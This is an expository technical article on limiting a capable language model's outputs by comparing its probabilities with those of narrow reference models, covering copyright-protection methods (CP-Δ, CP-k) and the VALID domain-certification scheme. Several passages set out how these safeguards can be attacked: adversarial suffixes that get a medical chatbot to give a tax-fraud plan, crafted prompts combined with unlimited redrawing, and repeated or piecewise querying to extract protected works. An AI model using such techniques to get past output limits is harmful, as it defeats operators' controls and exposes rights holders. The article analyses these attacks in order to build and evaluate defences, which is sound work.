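# Using narrow reference models to constrain the outputs of more capable generators

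## How one model's probabilities can limit another's

A general-purpose language model can explain a drug interaction, draft a tax return and recite pages of a famous novel, but operators often want only some of these abilities. A hospital may want a chatbot that covers only medicine, and a publisher may want a writing assistant that never reproduces someone else's book. One family of methods pairs the capable model, called the generator, with a reference model, which is usually much weaker and is trained only on permitted material. The generator proposes an output, and a program compares the probabilities that the two models assign to it. If the generator's probability is far higher than the reference model's, the program rejects or alters the output.

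The reference model only has to assign reasonable probabilities to permitted text and tiny ones to the rest. A limit on the combined system then follows from those probabilities by elementary probability theory. This is appealing because the reference model can be bad at the task itself, such as answering medical questions or writing well.

### The probability of a whole answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole answer, its likelihood, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a prompt x and an answer y made of tokens y₁ to yₙ:

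L(y | x) = L(y₁ | x) · L(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · L(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Training a model on a body of text means adjusting it to make the likelihood of that text as high as possible. Ordinary training software therefore already computes the likelihoods needed to compare two models, as Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*.

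A language model's probabilities for the next token add up to one, so a model trained only on medical text assigns most of its probability to medical continuations and has little left for anything else. It can still predict common words such as "the" and "of" in a sentence about tax fraud, but it gives low probabilities to the words that carry the subject, and these multiply across the sentence. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) uses a simplified example in which the reference model gives each token of an in-domain answer a probability of 0.05 and each token of an out-of-domain answer 0.01. The in-domain answer is five times as likely after one token and about 10³⁵ times as likely after fifty.

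Trained reference models tend to give foreign sentences low probability, but no theorem guarantees it. Training raises the probability of permitted sentences without specifically lowering that of any particular foreign one. Everything that follows relies on the reference model's probabilities and is only as reliable as they are.

### Why likelihood alone misleads

A cutoff on the reference model's likelihood alone, without the second model, can't reliably separate in-domain answers from out-of-domain ones. In the same stylised example, the fifty-token in-domain answer has a likelihood of about 10⁻⁶⁵, while a twenty-token out-of-domain answer has a likelihood of 10⁻⁴⁰. A cutoff between the two would refuse the in-domain answer and pass the out-of-domain one, purely because the in-domain answer is longer.

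Length is the crudest distortion, but Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) found a subtler one in images, described in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They trained a model on pictures of clothing, then gave it handwritten digits. The model assigned the digits higher likelihoods than the clothing because the digit images contain more empty background, which is easy to predict. To correct for this, they trained a second model on noise-corrupted copies of the clothing pictures, so that it learned little besides the background, and divided the first model's likelihood by the second's. The background is about equally probable under both models, so it cancels out and the ratio reflects the objects.

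Ren and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen foreign item is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen familiar one (1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing). On the clothing and digits, raw likelihood scored 0.089 and the ratio scored 0.994. On fragments of bacterial DNA, a harder and more realistic test, the ratio raised AUROC by much less, from 0.626 to 0.755.

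A more general argument for ratios dates from 1933. Suppose that every text comes from one of two known sources, in-domain or out-of-domain, and that an operator will tolerate refusing a fixed share of the in-domain texts. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that no rule lets through fewer out-of-domain texts than refusing a text when its probability under the out-of-domain source, divided by its probability under the in-domain source, exceeds a cutoff. Their lemma requires both distributions to be completely known, so *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017) describes it as applying mainly in ideal situations. Language does not meet this requirement. Zhang and Wischik's *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) notes that the out-of-domain distribution is hard to obtain and that published methods substitute a proxy for it.

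The choice of proxy matters a lot. In *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*, Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019) extended the likelihood ratio to text, using requests to task-oriented dialogue systems. They trained the background model on copies of the training sentences with random words replaced. On one dataset, the best version raised AUROC from 81.7 to 94.0 per cent. On another, where people had deliberately written the out-of-domain requests, the best version raised it only from 95.4 to 96.4 per cent, and two of the three ways of choosing replacement words lowered it.

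As a better proxy, Zhang and colleagues used the general language model from which the specialised one was made, which many developers already have. Because it models nearly all written language, it is a fair stand-in for text from outside the domain. Their score is the general model's probability divided by the specialised model's, and the systems in this field make the same comparison between a broad model and a narrow one. With posts from the 20 Newsgroups collection as the domain and film-review sentences as the out-of-domain text, raw likelihood from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had an AUROC of 0.008, while the ratio had an AUROC of 1.000.

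Text length again exaggerates the contrast. Likelihood's score of 0.008 means that it ranked almost every pair backwards, because the newsgroup posts are much longer than the review sentences. A detector that only flagged short texts would have done very well. Comparisons without that artefact are more informative. Against long film reviews, likelihood scored 0.755 and the ratio 1.000, while on short user requests close to the permitted ones, the scores were 0.821 and 0.917. The ratio also lost once or twice. On spam text messages, without any spam to train on, it scored 0.866 against 0.960 for plain likelihood. Spammers misspell words to get past filters, so the general model predicts the messages no better than the specialised one, which leaves little difference for the ratio to measure.

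That last failure matters less when the generator produced the text being tested, because a generator seldom produces text to which it assigns a low probability. A detector has to sort texts correctly on average, whereas a limit on a generator has to hold for the worst output, even if someone designed the prompt to break the limit.

### The likelihood ratio and two divergences

In this example, the generator gives only three answers to a prompt: a routine one, a good but unusual one, and a forbidden one. L is the probability the generator assigns to an answer, and G is the probability the reference model assigns to it. The answer's likelihood ratio is L divided by G, and the base-2 logarithm of the ratio expresses it in bits.

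| Answer | Generator, L | Reference, G | Ratio, L/G | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.83 | −0.26 |
| Unusual but good | 0.2 | 0.01 | 20 | 4.32 |
| Forbidden | 0.3 | 0.0001 | 3,000 | 11.55 |

The reference model spends its remaining 0.39 on answers that the generator never gives.

Two numbers summarise how far one whole distribution lies from another. The maximum divergence of P from Q is the largest log ratio that any output attains:

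D_max(P‖Q) = max over y of log₂ [P(y) / Q(y)]

The KL divergence (for Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler) is the average log ratio over outputs drawn from P:

D_KL(P‖Q) = sum over y of P(y) · log₂ [P(y) / Q(y)]

For the three answers, the maximum divergence of the generator from the reference model is 11.55 bits, set by the forbidden answer alone, and the KL divergence is 4.2 bits. Both are Rényi divergences, and *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) proves that the KL divergence never exceeds the maximum divergence. The KL divergence is the generator's average log probability ratio, while the maximum divergence is the largest such ratio, so a small KL divergence is weaker evidence of safety than a small maximum divergence.

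### The central inequality

Let M be the combined system: generator, reference model and acceptance rule together. Suppose the rule ensures that, for every output y,

M(y) ≤ 2ᵏ · G(y)

so that no output is more than 2ᵏ times as probable as it would be under the reference model alone. The number k is the threshold, in bits. Now take any set of outputs E, for instance every text that gives instructions for tax fraud. The probability that M produces something in E is the sum of M(y) over the members of E. Each term is at most 2ᵏ · G(y), so the sum is at most 2ᵏ times the sum of the G(y), and therefore

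M(E) ≤ 2ᵏ · G(E)

*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) applies this bound with E as the set of outputs substantially similar to a protected work. A model that never had access to the work should produce a near-copy only by chance, with a probability that shrinks exponentially as the work gets longer and that remains very small when multiplied by 2ᵏ. Checking outputs one at a time is enough, because van Erven and Harremoës show that the largest log ratio over all sets of outputs equals the largest over single outputs.

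If the reference model never receives the prompt, G(y) is a fixed number for each output, and the limit holds for every possible prompt. Such a limit is called a certificate, and Emde and colleagues build theirs this way. They concede that nobody can add up G over all forbidden outputs, because there are too many and no exact description of them exists. Their certificates therefore cover individual outputs, and the limit for a group of outputs can be much higher. If a harmful recipe has a million wordings and each has a limit of one in a billion, the limit for the recipe as a whole is one in a thousand.

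The average log ratio, which is the KL divergence, gives no such limit. If the 4.2 bits of KL divergence replaced k in the inequality, the forbidden answer could have a probability of at most about 0.002, but the generator gives it with probability 0.3. Vyas and colleagues do prove a version for KL divergence, but it requires the log ratio to stay close to its average except with some small probability δ, which is then added to the limit. The limit therefore doesn't rule out bad outputs with a total probability below δ, however improbable they are under the reference model.

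The proof also holds whatever E contains, so the inequality limits the unusual good answer in the same way. At k = 3 the system can give that answer with probability at most 8 × 0.01 = 0.08, though the generator alone would give it with probability 0.2. To restore the full 0.2, an operator has to raise 2ᵏ to 20, which raises the forbidden answer's limit by the same factor, to 0.002. That is tolerable only because the reference model assigns the good answer a hundred times the probability of the forbidden one. If it had assigned both 0.0001, any threshold that allowed the good answer a probability of 0.2 would have allowed the forbidden one the same probability.

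A low ratio also doesn't guarantee that an output is correct. A wrong dosage in ordinary medical prose can be quite probable under a small medical model. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that their reference model may fail to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings.

### Two acceptance rules at work

Rejection sampling draws outputs and keeps only those that pass a test. The simplest test is a hard rule, which accepts an answer if its log ratio is at most k and otherwise gives no answer (abstention). Vyas and colleagues also describe a probabilistic rule, which accepts an answer with probability min(1, 2ᵏ · G/L). With only one draw, the system behaves as follows for the three answers.

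| Rule | Routine | Unusual but good | Forbidden | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, k = 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Hard, k = 5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Hard, k = 12 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Probabilistic, k = 3 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.0008 | 0.4192 |

At 3 bits, the hard rule accepts ratios up to 8. This removes both the forbidden answer and the unusual good one, and leaves half of all requests unanswered. A limit of 5 bits, or a ratio of 32, works well here because it leaves both good answers intact. At 12 bits, every answer passes. The inequality still holds, but it only caps the forbidden answer's probability at 4,096 × 0.0001, or about 0.41, which is too high to offer any protection.

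The zeros in the "Forbidden" column are results for this prompt, while the guarantee at k = 3 is an upper limit of 0.0008. Another prompt could lead the generator to give the forbidden answer with a probability of 0.0008, and the hard rule would accept it if the reference model's probability for that answer is unchanged. Emde and colleagues point out the odd consequence that an attacker whose answer keeps getting refused has to make the generator less likely to write it.

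The probabilistic rule has no sharp cutoff. It always accepts the routine answer, and it accepts the unusual one with probability 0.4 and the forbidden one with probability 0.0027. The system gives each answer with probability L or 2ᵏ · G, whichever is smaller, so it keeps as much of each answer's probability as the limit permits. At 3 bits, this preserves some of the good answer's probability, but it also lets the forbidden answer through about once in 1,250 requests. The hard rule would have blocked the forbidden answer every time on this prompt.

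A fixed threshold in bits per answer works badly because real answers differ in length. In the stylised case of Emde and colleagues, the generator gives every token a probability of 0.1, and the log ratio of the generator's probability to the reference model's grows by 1 bit per token for an in-domain answer and 3.3 bits for an out-of-domain one. A threshold of 8 bits would refuse a ten-token in-domain answer and accept a two-token out-of-domain one. A threshold of 2 bits per token separates the two kinds of answer at any length. The multiplier in the inequality then grows with the answer, reaching 2¹⁰⁰ at fifty tokens. The limit on out-of-domain answers still shrinks with length as long as the reference model's likelihood for them falls faster than the multiplier rises. At fifty tokens, that likelihood is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and the limit is about 10⁻⁷⁰.

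### Redrawing instead of abstaining

A system that abstains on half of all requests is of little use, so the natural fix is to sample again after a refusal. Under the hard rule at k = 3, a second attempt raises the probability of the routine answer from 0.5 to 0.75 and cuts the probability of abstention to 0.25. With five attempts, abstention falls to 0.03, and with unlimited attempts the system always gives the routine answer. The probability of the unusual answer stays at zero because resampling only moves the refused probability to answers that can pass.

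Under the probabilistic rule, the forbidden answer can pass, so redrawing raises its probability too. A single draw is accepted with probability 0.5808. If the system redraws until something passes, every figure in the last row of the table is divided by 0.5808, which gives 0.861 for the routine answer, 0.138 for the unusual one and 0.0014 for the forbidden one. The last two are now each 13.8 times as likely as under the reference model, a difference of 3.78 bits, which exceeds the operator's threshold of 3. Vyas and colleagues prove that, in general, redrawing until acceptance raises the limit from k to k + log₂(1/ν), where ν is the probability that a single draw passes.

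With an innocent prompt, this adds little to the nominal 3 bits, but an attacker can make it add much more, because ν depends on the prompt. Suppose a crafted prompt makes the generator give the forbidden answer with probability 0.999 and the routine one with probability 0.001. The reference model does not receive the prompt, so its probabilities stay the same. A single draw still yields the forbidden answer with probability only 0.0008, but it now yields the routine answer with probability only 0.001, and otherwise yields no answer. A system that redraws until it gets an answer will need more than five hundred draws on average and will end with the forbidden answer in 44 per cent of cases, which raises the nominal 3 bits to 12.

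Limiting the number of attempts to a fixed T prevents this. Emde and colleagues prove that if the system makes at most T draws and then abstains, no output's probability exceeds T · 2ᵏ times its probability under the reference model, whatever the prompt. The limit holds partly because the system can abstain. They state the result for the per-token threshold, but the argument is the same. With ten attempts on the crafted prompt, the forbidden answer's probability is just under 0.008.

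### Three ways to use a second model

The most direct way to use the comparison is to accept or refuse whole answers. CP-k, a method for copyright protection, does this, and so does VALID, which keeps chatbots on their subject. These methods never alter the text the generator produces, but they can require extra samples or end in a refusal.

A system can instead apply the limit while it writes. At each step it replaces the generator's distribution over the next token with one that stays within a set distance of the reference model's distribution. The log ratios of the token probabilities add along a text, so if the maximum divergence at each step is at most k bits, it is at most kn bits for an answer of n tokens, and the inequality for sets of outputs still holds. The user always gets an answer, but the limit reduces capability by shifting the wording towards what the reference model would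 have written wherever the two models disagree. The reference model must read the same unfinished text as the generator, so a prompt or an earlier sentence may influence it.

Other methods steer generation by the difference between two models without limiting that difference. Contrastive decoding, for instance, favours tokens to which a strong model gives a much higher probability than a weak one does, whereas the acceptance rules reject outputs when the ratio of the two models' probabilities is too high. Such steering can improve text or shift its style, but the inequality does not apply without a ceiling on the ratio, so the evidence for these methods has to come from experiments.

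## Copyright protection by comparison with models that never saw the work

Developers train generative models on huge collections that include copyrighted works, and they often can't find and remove all of those works. Vyas and colleagues devised the accept-or-reject rule to keep such a model from reproducing the works while preserving most of what it learned from them.

The comparison is based on how American courts treat claims of copying. A plaintiff must show that the defendant had access to the work and that the defendant's own work is substantially similar to it. Two poets who independently write the same poem do not infringe each other's copyright. The natural comparison for a model trained on a novel is therefore a similar model trained without it. Any resemblance to the novel in the second model's output is coincidental. If the first model is hardly more likely to produce that resemblance,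 training on the novel made little difference.

### Near access-freeness

Let C be a protected work in the training data and safe_C a model trained without access to it. A model M is k-near access-free if, for every such work and every prompt x,

D(M(· | x) ‖ safe_C(· | x)) ≤ k

where D is either the maximum divergence or the KL divergence. With the maximum divergence, the central inequality applies directly: M is at most 2ᵏ times as likely as safe_C to produce something substantially similar to C. Unlike the reference model in VALID, safe_C reads the prompt.

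The definition lets developers choose the "safe" function, which assigns to each work a model trained without it. The most literal choice for a work C is the leave-one-out model, which is retrained after deleting every training item that contains C. A collection with a million protected works would need a million training runs.

The sharded-safe construction takes less compute and needs only two models. The developer splits the data into two shards and trains one model on each, q₁ and q₂. If a work appears in only one shard, the model trained on the other shard never saw it and can serve as its safe model. Each model may have memorised protected works from its own shard, but the construction still protects those works because the two models have memorised different ones. If a work may appear in up to m training items, the developer can use m + 1 shards to guarantee that at least one lacks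 it.

Vyas and colleagues also mention training the safe model on a small, carefully vetted collection, or only on material older than the work. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) keeps Vyas and colleagues' definition but uses a safe model trained on openly licensed text instead of shards.

Near access-freeness restricts what a model outputs, regardless of what its weights contain. A model that stored its entire training set could meet this standard by never outputting the protected parts. Differential privacy, an older and stricter standard, limits how much any single training item can change the trained model, usually by adding noise during training. Vyas and colleagues avoid the noise because copyright protection can tolerate small leaks: a few bits can reveal a medical diagnosis but are too little to amount to a copied work.

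### CP-Δ: keeping what two models share

Their first algorithm, CP-Δ, merges the two shard models into one. For the maximum divergence it takes the smaller of the two probabilities for each output and rescales the results to add up to one:

M(y | x) = min(q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x)) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of the two probabilities. For the KL divergence, the algorithm uses the geometric mean, √(q₁ · q₂), instead of the minimum.

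Vyas and colleagues illustrate this with two memorised works, one in each shard. Each model outputs the work from its own shard half the time, and the rest of the time the two models behave identically.

| | First work | Second work | All other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, q₁ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Model 2, q₂ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Smaller of the two | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After rescaling | 0 | 0 | 1 |

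Each model recites protected text half the time, but neither produces the text the other recites, so the combined model never produces either. Every other text becomes twice as probable as in either original model, which puts the combined model 1 bit from each. Combining the models by geometric mean gives the same result here.

In general, the smaller probability never exceeds either q₁ or q₂, so M(y | x) is at most q₁/Z and at most q₂/Z, which gives a limit of log₂(1/Z) bits. Z equals one minus the total variation distance between the two models, which is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the example that distance is 0.5, so the limit is 1 bit, which is exact. For the geometric mean, the proved limit is 2 · log₂(1/Z), which gives 2 bits in the example, twice the true figure.

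Under the minimum rule, the combined model's total variation distance from either component is no greater than the distance between the components. If two models differ by 1 per cent, and that 1 per cent consists of memorised works, combining them changes only about 1 per cent of the output and removes nearly all the copying. However, the components are each trained on half the data, so this bound doesn't measure whatever a model would have gained from the other half. If the two models have no outputs in common, Z is zero and no model can be near access-free with respect to both.

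### CP-k and smooth-CP-k

Computing Z for whole answers requires adding up the probabilities of every possible text, which nobody can do for a language model. CP-k avoids this sum and can use a generator trained on all the data. It applies the hard rule with unlimited redrawing to several reference models at once, so an output passes only if its log ratio to every safe model is at most k. Smooth-CP-k applies the probabilistic rule in the same setting, using whichever safe model gives the output the lowest probability.

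The acceptance rate ν affects the guarantee, the output quality and the number of draws. The guarantee is k + log₂(1/ν) bits, as before. The total variation distance between the filtered system and the original generator is at most 1 − ν, which limits the loss of quality, and the expected number of draws is 1/ν. At an acceptance rate of one half, the bound is 1 bit above k, each answer takes two draws on average, and up to half of the generator's probability moves to other outputs. At 1 per cent, the bound is 6.6 bits above k, each answer takes a hundred draws on average, and the output may bear little relation to what the generator would have written.

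The achievable ν depends on how far the generator departs from the safe models. Let d be the amount by which the generator's probability for an output exceeds the lowest probability any safe model gives it, summed over all outputs where it does. Smooth-CP-k accepts at least a fraction 1 − d of draws at any non-negative threshold k. CP-k is proved to accept at least (1 − d)/(1 + d) of draws if k is at least log₂(2/(1 − d)). When d is 0.5, smooth-CP-k accepts at least half of draws at any such threshold, while CP-k is guaranteed to accept at least a third if the threshold is at least 2 bits.

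CP-Δ is a special case of smooth-CP-k. If q₁ is the generator and k is zero, smooth-CP-k returns each output with probability proportional to the smaller of q₁ and q₂, which is the CP-Δ distribution. Rejection sampling draws from this distribution without computing Z.

### What the experiments found

Vyas and colleagues tested CP-k on CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training photographs. They added many copies of two other pictures, which stood in for protected works. The copies made up about 2 per cent of the data. They put the two pictures in different shards and trained three diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step: one on each shard and one on all the data. They set k to 500.

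The log ratios fell into two separate groups, and the high group contained all the copies and nothing else. CP-k rejected 3.5 per cent of the generator's images (ν = 0.965), so the guarantee was just under 501 bits. None of 2,000 images from the filtered system was a copy. That is good evidence that the method works on this task, although a sample this size can't rule out a copying rate of about one in a thousand.

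Even multiplied by 2⁵⁰¹, the safe model's probability of producing any particular picture is tiny. Vyas and colleagues use published estimates for CIFAR-10 to put that probability at about 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰, which leaves a limit below 2⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰. This assumes the safe model is about as likely to produce the protected picture as a typical photograph, and the limit covers only an exact copy. Part of the 500 bits comes from comparing the models over the entire sequence of denoising steps, because the probability of the finished picture alone is hard to compute.

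The language experiments used pairs of models trained on two disjoint parts of C4, a large collection of web text, and merged each pair with CP-Δ one token at a time. They didn't test CP-k. In the table, loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The average limit is the divergence per token, and entropy is the average unpredictability of the next token in the same units.

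| | 125 million parameters | 350 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, original models | 3.87 | 3.20 |
| Loss, minimum | 3.78 | 3.16 |
| Loss, geometric mean | 3.70 | 3.13 |
| Average limit, minimum | 0.508 | 0.228 |
| Average limit, geometric mean | 0.166 | 0.058 |
| Entropy | 3.637 | 3.225 |

Merging the two models improved prediction slightly, probably because averaging cancels some of their errors. The limits are much smaller than the entropy, so if every passage matched the average, the probability of copying one would fall exponentially with its length.

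Memorised passages don't behave like the average, however. Suppose that model 2 has memorised a novel and gives its next word a probability of 0.999, while model 1 gives that word 0.05. The smaller probability is 0.05 for the memorised word and at most 0.001 for all other words together. Rescaling raises the memorised word to at least 98 per cent. Using the geometric mean instead gives it at least 88 per cent. The guarantee still holds, but it allows about 4.3 bits for this one word, nearly all of the word's surprisal under model 1.

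In *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion* (2024), Abad, Donhauser and colleagues trained two models on separate sets of 3,000 examples for 50 passes, so that both memorised their data heavily, then tracked how probable the merged text was under each. Token-by-token CP-Δ drifted towards one model because it weighs both equally at every step, regardless of which has dominated the text so far. Their method, CP-Fuse, shifts weight to the other model whenever one starts to dominate. An earlier paper on CP-Fuse, *Strong Copyright Protection for Language Models via Adaptive Model Fusion* (2024), reports that CP-Δ reproduced substantially more memorised text than CP-Fuse did.

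CP-Δ still helps. Chen, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement*, duplicated 600 training samples 40 times each and prompted the models with each sample's first ten tokens. The continuations were further from the originals with token-level CP-Δ than without protection. The paper's other results are less encouraging. On next-word prediction with a small model trained on Stack Overflow posts, the merged model's loss fell between its two components' losses, so the improvement that Vyas and colleagues saw isn't guaranteed. Lowering the CP-k threshold to 1 left most of the actual limits above 1, because a stricter threshold also lowers the acceptance rate. For whole sentences from GPT-2, an older language model, the estimated divergence under token-level CP-Δ grew roughly in proportion to length.

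### What the safe model has to leave out

The limit is relative to the safe model. If a user pastes a poem into the prompt and asks the model to print it, the safe model will print it too, so near access-freeness allows the copy. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable and compare it to pasting text into a word processor. Chen and colleagues object that a defendant could choose a different safe model for each work and prompt, and that a company with more money could train better safe models and so claim a smaller k for the same product.

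The guarantee also assumes that a developer can keep every copy of a work out of its safe model's data. That was easy with two planted pictures, but a famous novel appears online in quotations, reviews, fan fiction and pirated copies. If excerpts fall into both shards, both models can memorise them and CP-Δ will keep them. Adding shards helps only up to a point, because a passage that appears in a thousand documents would need 1,001 shards under the general guarantee, leaving each model with about a thousandth of the data. Vyas and colleagues suggest grouping works by content or author before splitting, but concede that any such process will be approximate in practice.

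*Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2023) argues that the standard is too lenient because it misses protected expression that reaches the model through other documents, and too strict because it restricts uses that the law permits, such as repeating facts and ideas or quoting under fair use. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in language models, illustrates the lost capability with questions about a novel's plot. A safe model that never saw the novel could hardly answer them, so a near access-free model couldn't either.

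That last conclusion holds only for small k. Suppose the safe model would guess the murderer's name once in a thousand tries. Setting k to 10 bits then lets the full system name the murderer every time, while still preventing it from reproducing a page of the novel. A long and detailed plot summary is harder to allow, because it may need as high a threshold as a passage of protected prose. The likelihood ratio measures how much a text depends on having seen the work, so it can't separate facts from expression.

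### Risk over many prompts

The definition limits each answer separately, but people who use these systems send many prompts. Suppose a user sends n of them, and let g be the highest probability with which the safe model would copy the work on any of them. The chance that at least one answer copies the work is at most the sum of the separate chances, a rule called the union bound:

P(at least one copy in n answers) ≤ n · 2ᵏ · g = 2^(k + log₂ n) · g

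A thousand prompts therefore weaken the limit by about 10 bits, and a million weaken it by about 20. This is negligible for a long work, where a million prompts raise a limit of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ only to about 2⁻⁹⁸⁰. But a limit of one in a thousand per answer offers no assurance after a thousand prompts.

In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Cohen (2026) discusses an experiment in which Li, Shen and Kawaguchi queried an image generator repeatedly and kept the output closest to a target picture. With the picture's original caption as the prompt, the chance of an infringing image rose from 0.40 per cent on one try to 13.64 per cent over many tries. With prompts optimised for the attack, it rose from 8.52 to 77.36 per cent. Cohen takes this as strong evidence of weaknesses in CP-k, but notes that the CP-k theorem doesn't directly apply because the experimenters accepted a fixed share of outputs, those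 with the lowest ratios, instead of fixing k.

The limit loosens much faster when a user assembles a work from pieces. The probability of each answer may exceed the safe model's by up to k bits, so the probability of n answers together may exceed it by up to nk bits. For example, suppose the safe model would write each of a book's hundred passages with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, given the passages before it. At k = 50, the chance of getting the entire book in one answer is at most 2⁻⁴⁹⁵⁰. If a user requests one passage at a time, the limit for each passage is 2⁵⁰ · 2⁻⁵⁰ = 1, which gives the book no protection.

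Cohen proves that this can happen at any positive k. In his construction, the safe model answers every prompt with a fair coin flip, which reveals nothing about any book. The full model answers prompt j with a coin slightly biased towards the jth bit of the training data. At k = 0.1, it gives the correct bit 53.6 per cent of the time. Every answer satisfies the definition, but a user who repeats each prompt thousands of times and takes the majority answer recovers the entire training set.

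### Copying from a single prompt

Cohen's other counterexample, which builds on an observation by Thomas Steinke, needs only one prompt and applies to CP-Δ itself. He imagines a training procedure that produces an ordinary model and also stores an index from the ideas of each work to its full text. If a prompt matches an entry, the model returns the text. Ideas have no copyright protection, so a user can describe a book's themes quite innocently and receive the book. His example is a request for rhyming advice about proceeding in life, which returns Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!*

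Suppose only the first shard contains the book. On this prompt, model 1 returns the book with probability 1, and model 2 would produce it by chance with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The smaller of the two probabilities is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ for the book and zero for everything else, so after rescaling the book has probability 1. The CP-Δ theorem still holds, but its limit on this prompt is 1,000 bits, which excludes nothing. In the earlier example with two memorised works, the algorithm succeeded only because the models also had ordinary text in common.

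CP-k, by contrast, would reject the book each time and might never return an answer. With a cap on the number of draws, it would eventually abstain, so this counterexample is mainly an argument against merging models without a fixed threshold. The biased coin is the more fundamental objection because it satisfies a fixed k on every prompt.

Both constructions rely on a training procedure designed to leak, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still give useful protection in many natural settings. But he argues that the definition isn't sufficient, because it allows training procedures he calls tainted. A procedure is tainted if some fixed strategy lets users who know only a work's ideas extract protected text from any training set. Such users can't be at fault, since they don't know the expression they copy, so any adequate definition should exclude tainted procedures.

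### Cohen's clean room

Cohen's alternative is based on what a user would have done with a model trained without the work. He takes the idea from clean-room design, in which engineers build a compatible product from a description of what the original does, without seeing the original.

The definition compares the real model with hypothetical models, each retrained without one protected work and everything derived from it. A user is β-blameless if, for every protected work, they would copy it with probability at most β when using the model retrained without it. A training procedure is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user copies any protected work with probability at most κ when using the real model. The definition covers a user's entire interaction with the model, including repeated prompts and whatever the user assembles from the answers.

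Cohen proves that differentially private training meets this standard if the training data is "golden", meaning that at most one item in it derives from any protected work. The resulting limit is

κ = (e^ε · N + 1) · β + N · δ

where N is the number of protected works to which the data gives access, and ε and δ are the privacy parameters, with smaller values meaning stronger privacy. Cohen conjectures that a careful user can keep β to somewhere between one in a million and one in a billion. At ε = 5, with negligible δ and the lower figure for β, the risk comes to about 0.15 per cent for 10,000 works and 3 per cent for 200,000. At one in a million, the formula gives no useful limit for either.

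The result therefore suits small collections. Cohen considers a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items feasible but expensive, and perhaps enough for fine-tuning, but calls one large enough to pre-train a general model hopeless. Differential privacy also lowers a model's quality, and Chen and colleagues found the reduction significant. Nobody, including the user, can check that a user is blameless. The clean-room definition closes the gaps in near access-freeness but requires much stronger conditions on the data and the training.

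### Near access-freeness as evidence in a dispute

Vyas and colleagues hoped their definition would help lawyers and courts, but left open whether judges would accept it. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, whose objection Cohen quotes, argue that a defendant who copied from the plaintiff can't escape liability by showing that the same text was available elsewhere. Cohen agrees that the legal defence fails. If an output closely matches a training item, the defendant had access to that item through the model.

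*Probabilistic Analysis of Copyright Disputes and Generative AI Safety* (Chiba-Okabe, 2024) separates two uses of the guarantee. A developer deciding whether to release a model wants to know how often it will infringe, and a small k is relevant evidence if the safe model seldom produces anything similar to the protected work. A court judging a particular output can compare it directly with the plaintiff's work, and the rarity of such outputs has no bearing on whether the two are similar.

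The guarantee could still matter if the parties dispute whether the model ever trained on the work. Normally a close resemblance suggests that it did. Chiba-Okabe proves that near access-freeness limits this inference, because a resemblance can multiply the odds that the model trained on the work by at most 2ᵏ. If other evidence puts the probability at 10 per cent and k is 1, even a striking resemblance raises it to no more than about 18 per cent, well below the "more likely than not" standard that a civil court requires.

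This defence is narrow. A 20-bit limit lets the odds rise as much as a millionfold, so the image experiment's 501 bits would be worthless as evidence. The limit does not help a defendant when the training records already show that the work was included, which courts often treat as sufficient proof of access. Chiba-Okabe also finds the defence ethically debatable, because it works by making it harder for authors to discover that a developer used their work.

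Cohen proposes that the provider compensate users for infringement whenever the copied work appears too often in the training data, which experts for both sides could examine. This avoids arguments about k and the user's intent, but the policy still depends on golden data and differentially private training.

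## VALID: certifying that a medical chatbot stays on its subject

Keeping a chatbot to one subject is easier than protecting a million copyrighted works, because it takes only one reference model, trained on that subject. Protecting the works takes a set of reference models chosen so that each work is missing from at least one model's training data. Emde and colleagues call the guarantee for a chatbot "domain certification", and their algorithm is VALID, short for Verified Adversarial LLM Output via Iterative Dismissal.

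The paper's example is a health service whose chatbot refuses to help with tax fraud but produces a five-point plan when a user adds a string of odd characters to the request. Such strings can work on many requests, and users can share them. The operator loses money if people use the chatbot as a free general assistant, and its reputation suffers if someone publishes a harmful answer. In 2023 a meal-planning app attracted wide press coverage for suggesting toxic recipes to people who entered toxic ingredients. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but attackers keep finding ways around that training, and it puts no limit on what the next attack can achieve.

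### Atomic and domain certificates

The operator first chooses a set of forbidden outputs, F, which is smaller than the set of all outputs outside the domain. Emde and colleagues suggest asking whether an attacker would want an output and whether it could hurt anyone. A medical chatbot that repeats "The sky is blue" many times is off its subject, but nobody would gain or suffer from it. An operator might still forbid harmless outputs such as love poems, because so many users would request them and each one uses computing time.

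An atomic certificate covers one complete output y, word for word. It is a number ε_y such that

M(y | x) ≤ ε_y for every prompt x

where M is the whole system, as before. A domain certificate covers the forbidden set with one number:

M(y | x) ≤ ε for every prompt x and every y in F

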